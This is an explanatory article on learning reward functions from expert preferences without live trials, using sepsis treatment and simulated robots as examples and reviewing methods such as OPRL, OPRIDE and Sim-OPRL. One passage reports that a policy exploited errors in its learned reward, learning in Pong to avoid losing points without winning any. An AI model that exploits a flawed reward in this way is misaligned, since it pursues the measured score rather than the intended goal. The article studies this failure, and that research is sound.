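# Reinforcement learning from expert preferences in healthcare, robotics and manufacturing

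## Learning from an expert's preferences without live trials

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns which action to take in each situation to maximise a numerical score. The method works best when people can define the score in advance, as with points in a video game, and the program can practise for as long as it needs. Intensive care, factory robotics and production processes usually meet neither condition. For example, an experienced doctor can often judge which of two patients had the better course of treatment without being able to express that judgement as a formula, and hospitals will not let a partly trained program practise on patients.

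Preference-based reinforcement learning is useful when a program has no score to train on. An expert compares many pairs of possible courses of events, and the program infers a scoring formula from the answers. Offline reinforcement learning lets a program learn from recorded data alone when it cannot practise. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) note that researchers had rarely tackled the two problems together. They study how to choose pairs so that the expert has to answer few questions, and they name healthcare, robotics and manufacturing as fields where experts are available but experiments are hard.

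### A treatment example

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the immune system's response to an infection damages the body's own organs. WHO's *Sepsis* (2024), a fact sheet, reports 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths, a fifth of all deaths worldwide, from data published in 2020. Antibiotics and similar drugs treat the infection, but the patient's blood pressure may also fall too low to supply the organs. Doctors have two main ways of raising it. They can give intravenous fluids, mostly salt solutions, to fill the circulation, or vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels.

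In its guidelines for adults, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient, in the first three hours when sepsis has impaired the blood supply to the tissues. If blood pressure stays low, clinicians add a vasopressor, normally norepinephrine, and aim first for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg. If the tissues still lack blood after the initial treatment, the campaign's international panel accepts either generous or sparing use of further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Expert judgement might be worth collecting for decisions like this.

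Suppose a patient weighing 70 kilograms has received her 2.1 litres of fluid and her mean pressure is still 58 mm Hg. The doctor can give another half litre, start norepinephrine, or do both. A *policy* is a rule for making such choices in every situation, for instance "below 65 after the first fluids, start norepinephrine; otherwise wait an hour and measure again". A *trajectory* is the hourly record of what happens next, including her pressure, her urine output, and the fluid and drugs she received, until the end of her stay. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, and these numbers add up to a total for the trajectory. A hypothetical one might subtract 1 point for every hour below 65 mm Hg and half a point for every extra litre of fluid. In a *preference query*, a doctor compares her trajectory with another patient's and says which went better.

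The weakness in this example is the invented reward function. Nobody has shown that an hour of low blood pressure is as bad as two litres of surplus fluid, and few doctors would endorse that figure.

Intensive-care staff already use a score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), to track how badly a patient's organs are failing. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, it rates breathing, blood clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system and kidneys from 0 to 4 points each, with more points for worse function, so the total runs from 0 to 24. An acute rise of 2 points or more is a key criterion for diagnosing sepsis. A revised version, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025, but its developers left open whether it should replace the old score for diagnosing sepsis.

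A falling SOFA score has two drawbacks as a reward in place of experts' preferences. First, it can penalize recommended treatment. In the original version, according to the table of thresholds in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, a patient with a mean arterial pressure under 70 and no drugs gets 1 point for circulation. Once she receives norepinephrine, even at a low dose, she gets 3. A program trained on this score would therefore lose 2 points for starting the drug that guidelines recommend, before any benefit had shown in the other organs. Second, the score tracks survival only loosely. Pei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, calculated both versions for 1,089 patients with sepsis. When a patient who died in intensive care was compared with one who did not, both chosen at random, the patient who died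 had the higher score about 64 or 65 times in 100 (counting ties as half), compared with 50 expected by chance. Pei and colleagues note that physicians designed SOFA to measure organ failure, not to predict death.

### From choices to a policy

In the usual learning loop, a program runs its current policy and collects trajectories. It shows two of them to a person and records which one the person prefers. It then fits a reward function to all the answers so far, adjusting the function until the preferred trajectories tend to have higher total rewards. Finally, it trains the policy to maximize this estimated reward and uses the updated policy to collect new trajectories for the next comparison.

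Fitting needs an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the reward. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two trajectories, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

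Under the invented reward function used earlier, Patient A's total is −3, because she spent three hours below 65 mm Hg and had no extra fluid. Patient B's total is −2, because she spent one hour below 65 and had two extra litres. The model gives a probability of 0.73 that a doctor will prefer B's course. If the doctor does, the fitting procedure counts a small error of −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the doctor prefers A's, the error is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the program has to reduce the penalty for hours of low pressure or increase the penalty for litres of fluid. Determining which to change requires more pairs, in which the hours and the litres vary separately.

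The formula depends only on the differences between totals, so adding the same amount to every total changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore show that one treatment was better than another, but not whether either was good in itself. The formula also treats people as almost perfectly consistent once the gap is wide enough, which they are not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this by supposing that one answer in ten is a coin toss, so no predicted probability can rise above 0.95.

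A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. Singling out one of 1,000 candidate reward functions therefore takes at least ten answers, even from an expert who never errs. Most answers carry less than one bit. When the current reward function predicts a choice with probability 0.88, the answer carries about half a bit at best, because it will usually confirm the prediction. Even when the reward function gives both options equal probability, the answer is noise if the two trajectories really are equally good.

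Many programs train several reward functions on different samples of the expert's answers, then show the expert pairs on which those functions disagree. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

### Non-experts and simulated robots

The basic idea of the loop is older than 2017, and Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, credit work from 2012 and 2014. They scaled the idea up from small problems with hand-made features to neural networks trained on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari video games.

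The judges were mostly contractors with no special knowledge, who received a description of one or two sentences for each task. They watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and could choose either clip, call them equal or say that they could not compare them. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers per task brought the policy's performance close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 5,500 answers per game, the program improved on most of the seven Atari games and sometimes matched ordinary reinforcement learning. However, with human answers it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the American minimum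 wage, compared with 25 dollars for computing.

They also taught behaviour for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 queries, which the researchers answered themselves in less than an hour.

On the same tasks, the experiments also compared human labels with *simulated labels*, which are preferences that a computer works out from the known true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. These results help in interpreting experiments that report only simulated labels, but they come from a single run per task with human judges, on tasks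 that anyone can judge at a glance.

All this depended on the policy being free to fail during training. The first clips showed an untrained policy moving at random, and the simulated robot could fall over as often as it needed to, using up only computing time. A good Atari policy also takes thousands of hours of play, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

In another experiment in the study, Christiano and colleagues used simulated labels and collected all the comparisons at the start of training, which gave poor results. As the policy improved, it reached situations that none of the early clips had shown. The estimated reward was partly wrong there, and the policy kept maximising the wrong part. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give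 feedback during training, not only before it.

### What changes when nobody may experiment

A learning program cannot experiment on a patient with sepsis as it did on the simulated robot. Pace and colleagues note that the timing, dose and combination of treatments are critical in intensive care, and that a wrong decision can cause severe complications or death. Doses that are too low or too high are both risky. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, only about half of patients in septic shock respond to fluid, and too much of it may harm them. Norepinephrine also has risks, including disturbed heart rhythm. The best starting dose and timing remain unclear, so a program could learn from varying them, but it may not do so on patients because a poor choice could harm them.

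Doctors experiment on patients in clinical trials, but these compare a few strategies that physicians already consider defensible. The 2026 review article *Sepsis*, for example, cites two trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, that compared sparing use of fluid with another strategy and found no significant difference in deaths. A learning program has to try thousands of variations, starting from behaviour that no physician would defend. Learning by trial and error is also risky in a factory, where a robot arm strong enough to lift a car door can injure the worker next to it, and a badly chosen production setting may ruin a batch that took days and expensive material to make.

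In a hospital, offline reinforcement learning uses records of past stays instead of live trials. For each hour of a stay, the records contain the patient's condition, what the staff did and the condition that followed. A program can use these records to fit a *transition model*, which predicts the patient's next condition from the present one and the action taken. It can then run a policy inside the model to produce a *simulated rollout*, a step-by-step prediction of an imaginary patient's course. As with the simulated robot, the policy can make mistakes there without harming anyone.

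The transition model is only as good as the *coverage* of the records, meaning how well they include the situations and actions that the best policy would visit. Suppose no doctor ever gave four extra litres to a patient with a weak heart. The model will still produce a prediction for that case, and the prediction may be far too favourable. Training makes this worse because it searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and a treatment whose reward is greatly overestimated looks the same as an excellent one.

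*Pessimism* is the standard remedy: the program marks down actions whose results the data leave uncertain. In practice Pace and colleagues train five transition models and five reward functions, each on a different sample of the data, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The policy then maximises

estimated reward − λ_R × (disagreement about the reward) − λ_T × (disagreement about what happens next),

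where the two weights λ set how cautious it should be. Theory does not give their values in a form that anyone can compute, so the user has to choose them.

A small example in the same paper shows how caution can lead to a worse choice. There are two possible actions and one good outcome. The first action leads to the good outcome with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. Because the records are poor, the model estimates 0.5 for both, with a possible error of 0.4 for the first action and 0.1 for the second. In the worst case, the first action's probability is therefore 0.1 and the second's is 0.4. A pessimistic policy picks the second action and reaches the good outcome half as often as it could have. That may still be acceptable to a hospital, since the alternative is to trust estimates that nothing in the records supports. But this caution also means that an offline policy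 will seldom stray far from what doctors have already done.

The expert's answers also cannot fill gaps in the records. Answers to preference queries improve the reward function, which represents what doctors want for the patient. However many the expert gives, they will not correct the transition model, which predicts how the patient's body responds to a drug.

### Three kinds of material to compare

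Somebody who wants to put two trajectories before an expert can get them from live trials, from records or from simulated rollouts.

Live trials provide the most information because the expert sees what really happens when the policy acts, and each trial also improves the transition model. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to limit the danger. The program first uses recorded expert behaviour to find a set of policies that contains the expert's own with high probability, then runs live comparisons only between policies in that set. This reduces the number of dangerous trials, but someone still has to allow live trials.

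Records carry no such risk, and everything in them happened, but they show only what past staff chose to do. If every doctor treated a certain kind of patient the same way, the records contain no pair that would let an expert compare that treatment with an alternative. Many recorded pairs are also irrelevant because they compare two mediocre courses of action that a good policy would never follow.

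With simulated rollouts, the program can construct specific comparisons, such as one between two promising policies that differ on a single decision. Pace and colleagues note a practical advantage as well, which is that the expert does not see real patients' data, which hospitals guard closely. However, the expert is judging a course of events that the model may have predicted wrongly. In Pace and colleagues' sepsis simulation, where a computer supplied all the answers, reaching the same target took about 75 queries with live trials in the simulator, 225 with simulated rollouts and 642 with records.

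### What a budget of questions costs

Figures like these count queries, and a count of queries is not yet a cost. The expert time that a query budget uses up is

queries × minutes per query × experts per query,

and to this one has to add the number of rounds in which the experts must be recalled. The rounds stay a separate item, since they are not minutes. They stand for delay and for the trouble of getting busy people back to the task.

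Answering 700 queries about one of the simulated robots takes about 47 minutes of contractor time, with one contractor per query and about 4 seconds per answer. If a doctor needs 5 minutes to read two treatment histories, and three doctors answer each query because they may disagree, 200 queries about sepsis would take 50 hours of specialist time. The 5 minutes and the three doctors are assumptions, and different ones could easily halve or double the total.

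How long an expert takes to answer a query depends heavily on what they have to look at. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, and that beyond a certain length the time grew in proportion to the clip. Longer clips taught the program more per question but less per frame. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had shown whole trajectories, using less than ten times the human time. Short clips may not save time in the same way in medicine, because an hour of a patient's stay can be impossible to judge without the hours around it.

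The number of rounds depends on how the program picks its questions. If it draws pairs at random from the records, it can send them all to the experts at once. If each question builds on earlier answers, the program has to refit its reward function between rounds, and the experts have to wait or come back. Pace and colleagues requested their sepsis labels in batches of 100 to save computing time. At that size, 200 queries take two rounds. Batches of 10 would allow a more careful choice of questions but take twenty rounds. No expert has to wait when the labels are simulated, so experiments that use simulated labels don't have this reason to limit the number of rounds.

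Researchers still consider the number of queries an unsolved problem. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the inefficient use of queries in offline preference learning to poorly chosen questions and to policies that exploit errors in the learned reward function. Choosing better questions would reduce the number of queries, the first factor in the formula. The time a specialist takes per query and the number of specialists needed for a useful answer can only be measured by asking real people.

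## Asking about recorded behaviour

The simplest way to consult an expert without live trials is to show them pairs of behaviours from existing records. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) set out this idea. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) developed it into OPRL, a method that needs neither a simulator nor a transition model.

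The program cuts the recorded trajectories into snippets, and the expert compares a few random pairs. The program then trains seven reward models on the answers. These are neural networks that differ only in their random starting values. For each of many further candidate pairs, the program computes p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that rate the first snippet higher. The result is 0 when all seven agree and about 0.245 when they split four to three. The expert compares the pair with the highest result, and the program retrains the models after each round of answers. Once the limit on comparisons is reached, the program uses the learned reward to score every recorded step, and an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the scored records.

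### Tasks on which the reward matters

Before testing the method, Shin and colleagues checked whether the usual test tasks could be used to distinguish a good learned reward from a useless one. In D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated tasks, they replaced all the true rewards with zero or with their average. On many tasks this hardly changed the policy's score. On one dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the policy scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,935 with the constant one. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the policy scored slightly higher with the constant reward than with the true one.

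Many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression, which copies the recorded actions when all rewards are zero. Copying works well if the records come from experts, so a sepsis policy trained on good doctors' records could do well even if it learned nothing from the preference queries. Any test of preference learning therefore needs a comparison with a policy trained without rewards.

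Shin and colleagues kept five tasks on which a useless reward clearly hurt performance. Two involve moving a ball to a target in a maze, and the others are a highway merge, a robot arm in a kitchen, and HalfCheetah with records of random movement. In the larger maze, the policy scored 134.6 with the true reward and 34.5 with every reward set to zero.

### Random pairs against disagreement

The main comparison used simulated labels, with 10 queries for the small maze, 15 for the medium maze and 200 for HalfCheetah. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. Each figure is a trimmed mean of three runs, which gives less weight to the best and worst run.

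| Task | Random pairs, mean | Disagreement, mean | Random pairs, trimmed mean | Disagreement, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random records | 96.1 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 101.6 |
| Highway merge | 110.1 | 89.0 | – | – |
| Kitchen arm | 79.6 | 105.0 | 75.2 | 138.5 |

Only fifteen comparisons were enough to bring the policy most of the way to what it could learn from a true reward on a million recorded steps. The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement is much weaker. Shin and colleagues conclude that it beat random pairs on all five tasks, but in their own figures for the highway merge, random pairs did better. In the medium maze, disagreement led by 15 points, but by less than 1 with the trimmed mean, which suggests that one of the three runs with random pairs failed and the other two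 went well.

The ranking also depends on the algorithm that then trains the policy. When Shin and colleagues replaced advantage-weighted regression with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic algorithm, choosing pairs at random scored 87.0 in the small maze, while choosing them by disagreement scored 54.8.

A more accurate reward model did not always produce a better policy either. Shin and colleagues also tried choosing pairs by information gain, which favours pairs on which the individual models are confident but disagree. After ten rounds in the medium maze, the resulting reward model ranked 82% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the model trained on randomly chosen pairs. The policies trained with these two reward models scored almost the same, 71.0 and 71.6.

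### Answers from people

Two small experiments used preferences from real people. In the first, one of the researchers compared snippets of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze, and preferred those that fitted a counter-clockwise orbit. No recording contained a complete orbit, but the policy learned to circle the maze by joining pieces of different recordings.

In the second, six participants taught the robot the same orbit and to reach a target in the medium maze. All six succeeded with the orbit. For the target, each participant answered 100 random queries, and the program then learned from 15 of those answers. Policies trained on one person's answers scored 119.8 on average when the 15 were chosen at random and 117.3 when the program chose them by disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When the answers were chosen from all 600 pooled together,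 the scores were 122.5 for random choice and 122.6 for disagreement.

These human answers were therefore good enough to learn from, but choosing the pairs carefully did not improve the results. Shin and colleagues suggest that a pool of 100 is too small for the choice to matter. They had collected the answers in advance because the program could not retrain seven networks quickly enough between questions. This is the problem of rounds described in the previous section, and it arose even with volunteers and a toy maze. They do not report how long each answer took. Answering also required no expertise, since anyone can see whether a dot is moving towards a target.

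### An error bound for recorded comparisons

Shin and colleagues tested OPRL only by experiment. Pace and colleagues later proved a limit on how far its policy can fall short of the best one, assuming a version that also fits a transition model and applies pessimism. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ H · R_max · C_T · √(c_T · L_T / N_o) + 2 · α · κ · C_R · √(c_R · L_R / N_p).

The shortfall is the difference in expected total reward between the best policy and the learned one. The first term comes from errors in predicting what happens next. It shrinks with the square root of N_o, the number of recorded steps, and grows with the length H of a trajectory and the largest possible total reward R_max. The second term comes from errors in estimating what the expert wants, and shrinks with the square root of N_p, the number of queries. c_T and c_R are unspecified constants, and L_T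 and L_R are logarithms that grow slowly with the range of models the program considers.

Each term has its own coverage factor. C_T compares the transition model's possible error on the situations and actions of the best policy with its error on the recorded ones. It is at most the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded staff took it. If the best policy gives a drug in half of all cases and doctors gave it in one case in a hundred, that ratio is 50. If doctors never gave it, the ratio is infinite and puts no limit on C_T.

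C_R does the same for the reward. It is the average disagreement between plausible reward functions on pairs that include a trajectory of the best policy, divided by their average disagreement on pairs from the records. Because of the square root, a C_R of 3 requires nine times as many queries as a C_R of 1 for the same guarantee.

The factor α is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 when the program chooses pairs by disagreement. Choosing by disagreement can therefore help, but the proof does not guarantee that it will, which is consistent with the mixed results in the mazes.

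The remaining factor, κ, reflects how little we learn from an expert's answer when the choice is obvious. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 9.5 if two totals can differ by at most 2 points, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. With multipliers like these and unknown constants, nobody can use the formula to calculate a query budget, but it does show how the parts depend on each other. Suppose a hospital will accept a shortfall of 20 points. If gaps in the records account for 10, the reward term can account for the other 10. If the gaps account for 15, the reward term can account for only 5, and the experts have to answer four times as many queries.

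### Why some records waste queries

Suppose the doctors in one hospital gave every patient whose blood pressure stayed low after the first fluids exactly one more litre before starting norepinephrine. The doctors' true reward function subtracts 1 point for each hour below 65 mm Hg and x points for the extra litre, where x is unknown.

Patient A spent three hours with pressure below 65 and Patient B spent one, so their totals are −3 − x and −1 − x. The difference is 2 whatever x is, so the probability that a doctor prefers B's course is 0.88. A thousand such comparisons would establish how bad an hour of low pressure is but leave x as uncertain as before.

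Suppose the best treatment is to start norepinephrine at once and skip the litre, and that this would mean two hours below 65, for a total of −2. This is better than Patient B's course if x is more than 1 and worse if x is less. We would learn more about x from one comparison of these two courses than from all the recorded pairs together, but no patient in the records was treated this way.

Choosing pairs by disagreement does not help. Suppose one reward model sets x at 0 and another sets it at 2. They make identical predictions for every recorded pair, so disagreement gives the program no basis for choosing a query. On the missing pair, they predict that a doctor prefers the new treatment with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The numerator of C_R is then 0.46 and its denominator is 0, so the bound provides no guarantee. If a few patients had received a different amount of fluid, and this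 raised the average disagreement on recorded pairs to 0.046, C_R would be 10 and the guarantee would require a hundred times as many queries as with a C_R of 1.

Pace and colleagues built a toy problem with the same flaw. Every recorded path passes through a state with a penalty, so comparing paths reveals the penalty only slowly. With simulated labels, OPRL needed about 32 random queries, or 30 chosen by disagreement, to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Only 4 queries about simulated rollouts were needed to get that close.

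OPRL also needed fewer queries on HalfCheetah when the records were better, again with simulated labels. With pairs chosen at random, it reached the same target after about 108 queries using records of random movement, 63 using records of a mediocre policy and 47 when expert runs were mixed in. Choosing pairs by disagreement reduced the 108 queries to 71 but the 47 only to 45, so choosing queries carefully helped most when the records were poor.

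Records do not have to contain the best course from beginning to end. The orbiting robot's records contained no full orbit, but they included movement along every part of the route. In a hospital, some patients might have received norepinephrine early and others little fluid, and a program could combine the two. Records that contain only the best behaviour are not ideal either. In the toy problem, Pace and colleagues found that when every trajectory followed the best policy, the trajectories were so alike that there was little to compare.

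### Questions about the best policy

OPRL selects queries to reduce uncertainty about the reward everywhere, so it may use several to determine exactly how bad two terrible treatments are, when it would be enough to establish that both are worse than a third.

In OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues therefore choose pairs by their *value*, the total reward that a policy can expect from a situation onwards. The program trains several reward models on different samples of the answers and then a value function for each. It looks for the two recorded snippets, τ1 and τ2, and the two value functions, V_i and V_j, with the largest

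|(V_i(τ1) − V_j(τ1)) − (V_i(τ2) − V_j(τ2))|.

Suppose one value function gives τ1 10 points and τ2 4, and another gives them 5 and 9. τ1 is ahead by 6 under the first and τ2 is ahead by 4 under the second, so the pair scores 6 + 4 = 10. Whichever snippet the expert prefers, the answer will count against one of the two value functions.

OPRIDE also includes a new form of pessimism, which lowers the discount factor where the value functions differ most. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies each reward by this factor once for every step it lies in the future. Lowered values between 0.7 and 0.8 worked well. At 0.7, a reward ten steps ahead keeps less than 3% of its value, compared with about 90% at 0.99, so the policy has less reason to pursue distant rewards that may be errors.

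The limit was ten queries per task, with snippets of 50 steps. On ten tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm pushes, sweeps and inserts objects, OPRIDE's reported average was 65.3, though the ten scores listed average 67.3. OPRL scored 30.4. Information directed reward learning, an older method that also looks for questions about the best policy, scored 57.0. On six AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, OPRL 27.1 and information directed reward learning 52.8. Most of OPRIDE's gain over OPRL thus seems to come from asking about the best policy at all, and less from its particular way of doing so.

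Another experiment kept the new discounting and varied only the choice of questions. Over seven Meta-World tasks, random pairs gave an average score of 58, pairs chosen by disagreement 57 and OPRIDE's pairs 83. Two tasks account for much of the difference. In the same order, the scores were 13.8, 9.7 and 79.0 on inserting a peg, and 28.7, 18.2 and 78.5 on sweeping. On reaching for a target, all three methods scored between 83 and 88.

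Yang and colleagues also trained policies on useless rewards, the check that Shin and colleagues had shown to be necessary. With all rewards set to zero, the arm scored 57.5 on the pushing task, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE, so ten answers barely improved the score there. In a football task, training on the true reward with its sign reversed gave a score of 44.0, compared with 45.4 for OPRIDE. On sweeping, however, zero rewards gave 29.0 and OPRIDE 78.5. OPRL scored only 10.6 on the pushing task, far below the score with zero rewards, so a reward function learned from too few answers can evidently be worse than none.

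The theory in the paper assumes human labellers, but the main account of the experiments describes none, so its figures cannot be treated as results from real people. The proof also does not show that OPRIDE avoids the coverage problem, because it applies to a related procedure that draws new trajectories from candidate policies, while OPRIDE can only choose among recorded ones. OPRIDE also retrains its models after every answer, so ten queries require ten rounds of retraining.

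### Questions about single actions

An expert can also compare two actions in the same situation instead of two courses of events. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, use such comparisons to improve a policy trained on records that already contain rewards. At regular intervals during training, their program compares the action in each record with the action the current policy would choose in the same situation. The pairs that differ most are candidates to show the expert.

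Some of the policy's choices will be unlike anything in the data. If the program learned that such an action was good, it might raise its estimates for a whole region that the records do not cover. To avoid this, a separate network gives each action a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the records. The program asks only about actions that score above

δ = μ − nσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the data, and the user chooses n. A small n keeps the questions close to recorded practice. In the sepsis example, the program might ask about a slightly earlier dose of norepinephrine but not about ten times the usual dose.

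CQL then uses the preferred action instead of the recorded one as its reference, and lowers the estimated value of the policy's own choice relative to that reference. This penalty is strong when the policy's choice is far from the data and almost disappears when it is close.

Zhou and colleagues allowed 90,000 queries, compared with 100,000 in OAP, the earlier method they build on. A stronger policy, rather than a person, supplied the labels by comparing its own value estimates for the two actions. A person would need 100 hours to answer 90,000 queries at 4 seconds each, the time contractors needed for short clips of simulated robots. At the 5 minutes assumed earlier for a pair of treatment histories, the same number would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

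On nine D4RL movement tasks the method averaged 91.4, compared with 79.1 for plain CQL and 82.3 for OAP. On six AntMaze tasks it averaged 75.8, compared with 49.0 for CQL and 48.6 for OAP. Limiting questions to actions near the data mattered mainly in the mazes, where the records cover less of what can happen. However, CPI, an offline method that involves no questions, averaged 89.9 on the movement tasks and 69.3 in the mazes. With 90,000 flawless answers, the method scored 1.5 points higher than CPI on the movement tasks and 6.5 higher in the mazes.

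These answers contained a different kind of information from those OPRL collects. An expert comparing two finished courses of treatment only has to say which went better. An expert comparing two actions must predict what each will lead to, and can therefore add knowledge of consequences that is missing from the records. The stronger policy's answers reflected such knowledge because Zhou and colleagues trained it with an algorithm that continues learning through live interaction. A doctor's prediction about an unusual dose would be far less reliable.

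### Situations worth a label

If an expert can judge only a few situations, the choice of situations matters as much as the choice of pairs. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study this problem with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Their program starts with records that contain no rewards and can look up the reward for only a limited number of situations. It gives all other situations a reward of zero, or the lowest possible reward, and trains a policy on the result. The rewards it looks up are already known for each test environment, so this work also involves no human judges.

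Some of the tested strategies need only the records. The program can label the situations that occur most often, or pick situations at random, which sometimes works surprisingly well because a rare situation can matter a great deal. A third strategy starts with common situations and gradually shifts to those that lead to the most valuable situation found so far. In a hospital, this would mean working backwards from patients who recovered to the decisions made just before their recovery.

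Other strategies identify useful labels by trial and error. With 100 situations and a budget of 5 labels, there are about 75 million possible selections, too many to test. A greedy search adds one label at a time, choosing the one that improves the policy most, and needs only 490 tests. Chaudhari and colleagues found that this often came close to the best selection.

They report that choosing labels well produced nearly optimal policies with far fewer labels than complete labelling would need. Some of the useful labels guided the policy along the best course, and others helped it return to a good course after a mistake. Doctors who judged only textbook recoveries would provide only the first kind, so the policy would lack the labels it needed when a patient unexpectedly got worse.

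The greedy search has a drawback for medicine, though, because each of its 490 tests measures a newly trained policy's performance. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that in practice this could mean deploying the policy and observing the result. A hospital would have to run those tests in a simulator or use the strategies that need only records.

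## Asking about simulated patients: the sepsis experiment

Doctors who compare recorded patients can judge only the treatments those patients received. If the most useful comparison involves a course of treatment that nobody followed from beginning to end, a program has to construct that course. Pace and colleagues designed Sim-OPRL to do this and tested it on simulated patients with sepsis. They released a first version of the paper in June 2024 and presented the final one in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A computer gave all the answers in place of doctors, but the figures are still a starting point for estimating how much of a doctor's time such a method would need.

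### How Sim-OPRL chooses a question

The program first trains the five transition models mentioned in the first section, using only the records. Their predictions tend to be similar for treatments that are common in the records and to differ for rare ones. The program uses the average of the five to predict what happens next, and relies on it less where the models' predictions differ.

It also keeps five reward models, which are guesses at what the expert wants. They start out almost random and improve with each round of answers. For each of the five, the program looks for the policy that would be best if that guess were right. It does so by running policies in the average transition model and maximising

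reward according to this guess − λ_T × (disagreement about what happens next).

This produces five candidate policies. The program runs each of them ten times in the transition model, which gives 50 simulated patients. It then selects the pair of patients on which the reward models disagree most, measured by the gap between their highest and lowest estimates of the probability that the expert will prefer the first patient. The expert judges that pair, and the program retrains the reward models on all the answers so far, finds new candidate policies and chooses another pair. When the query budget runs out, it trains a final policy on the average of the five reward models, with penalties for both kinds of uncertainty.

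Suppose the reward models agree that low blood pressure is bad but disagree about how harmful extra fluid is. The best policy under one model gives fluid generously, while the best policy under another starts norepinephrine early. Simulated patients from these two policies therefore differ in how much fluid they receive, the treatment in dispute. The reward models may also disagree widely about how bad it would be to withhold both treatments, but none of the five candidate policies does that, so the program, unlike OPRL, makes no queries about it.

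The program looks for situations in which its estimate of what the expert wants is uncertain, because the expert's answers can resolve that uncertainty. Those answers wouldn't help it predict what a treatment will do, so it avoids treatments whose effects it can't predict.

### A star with five states

Pace and colleagues illustrate the method with the toy problem from the previous section, which they call the Star MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a task with situations (called states), actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The star has a centre and four outer states, called here the start, the bottom, the exit and the unknown. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the program stays where it is.

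The 40 recorded trajectories follow only two routes. One goes from the start through the centre to the bottom, and the other from the bottom through the centre to the exit. None goes directly from the start to the exit, although both halves of that route occur in the data. The unknown state never appears.

If r stands for the reward in each state, the difference between the two recorded routes is

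(r_start + r_centre + r_bottom) − (r_bottom + r_centre + r_exit) = r_start − r_exit.

Both routes include the bottom state, so its penalty cancels out when they are compared. A policy's important decision is at the centre, where it chooses between the bottom and the exit. That choice depends on r_exit − r_bottom, which an expert can't reveal by comparing the two recorded routes, however many times they do it. Only trajectories with an occasional failed move help, because they linger in the bottom state or never reach it. OPRL presumably learned about the penalty from these trajectories.

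The transition model, however, has learned both halves of the direct route and can join them, so the expert can be asked to compare start–centre–exit with start–centre–bottom. The difference between these two is r_exit − r_bottom, which is the quantity the program needs. This is why Sim-OPRL came within 20 points of the best policy after about 4 queries, while recorded pairs required about 30.

Pace and colleagues sent out the questions for this problem in batches of four. A typical run needed only one batch to reach the target, so the program had chosen all its questions before it received any answer. The advantage in the star thus came mainly from being able to build the right pair, and much less from adapting later questions to earlier answers. This would help busy experts, since they could answer everything in one sitting.

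They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without pessimism in the final policy, the score dropped. Without pessimism in the rollouts, the program needed more queries, because it queried places whose value it could not estimate anyway. Picking the two candidates with the greatest disagreement, instead of any two, was also important.

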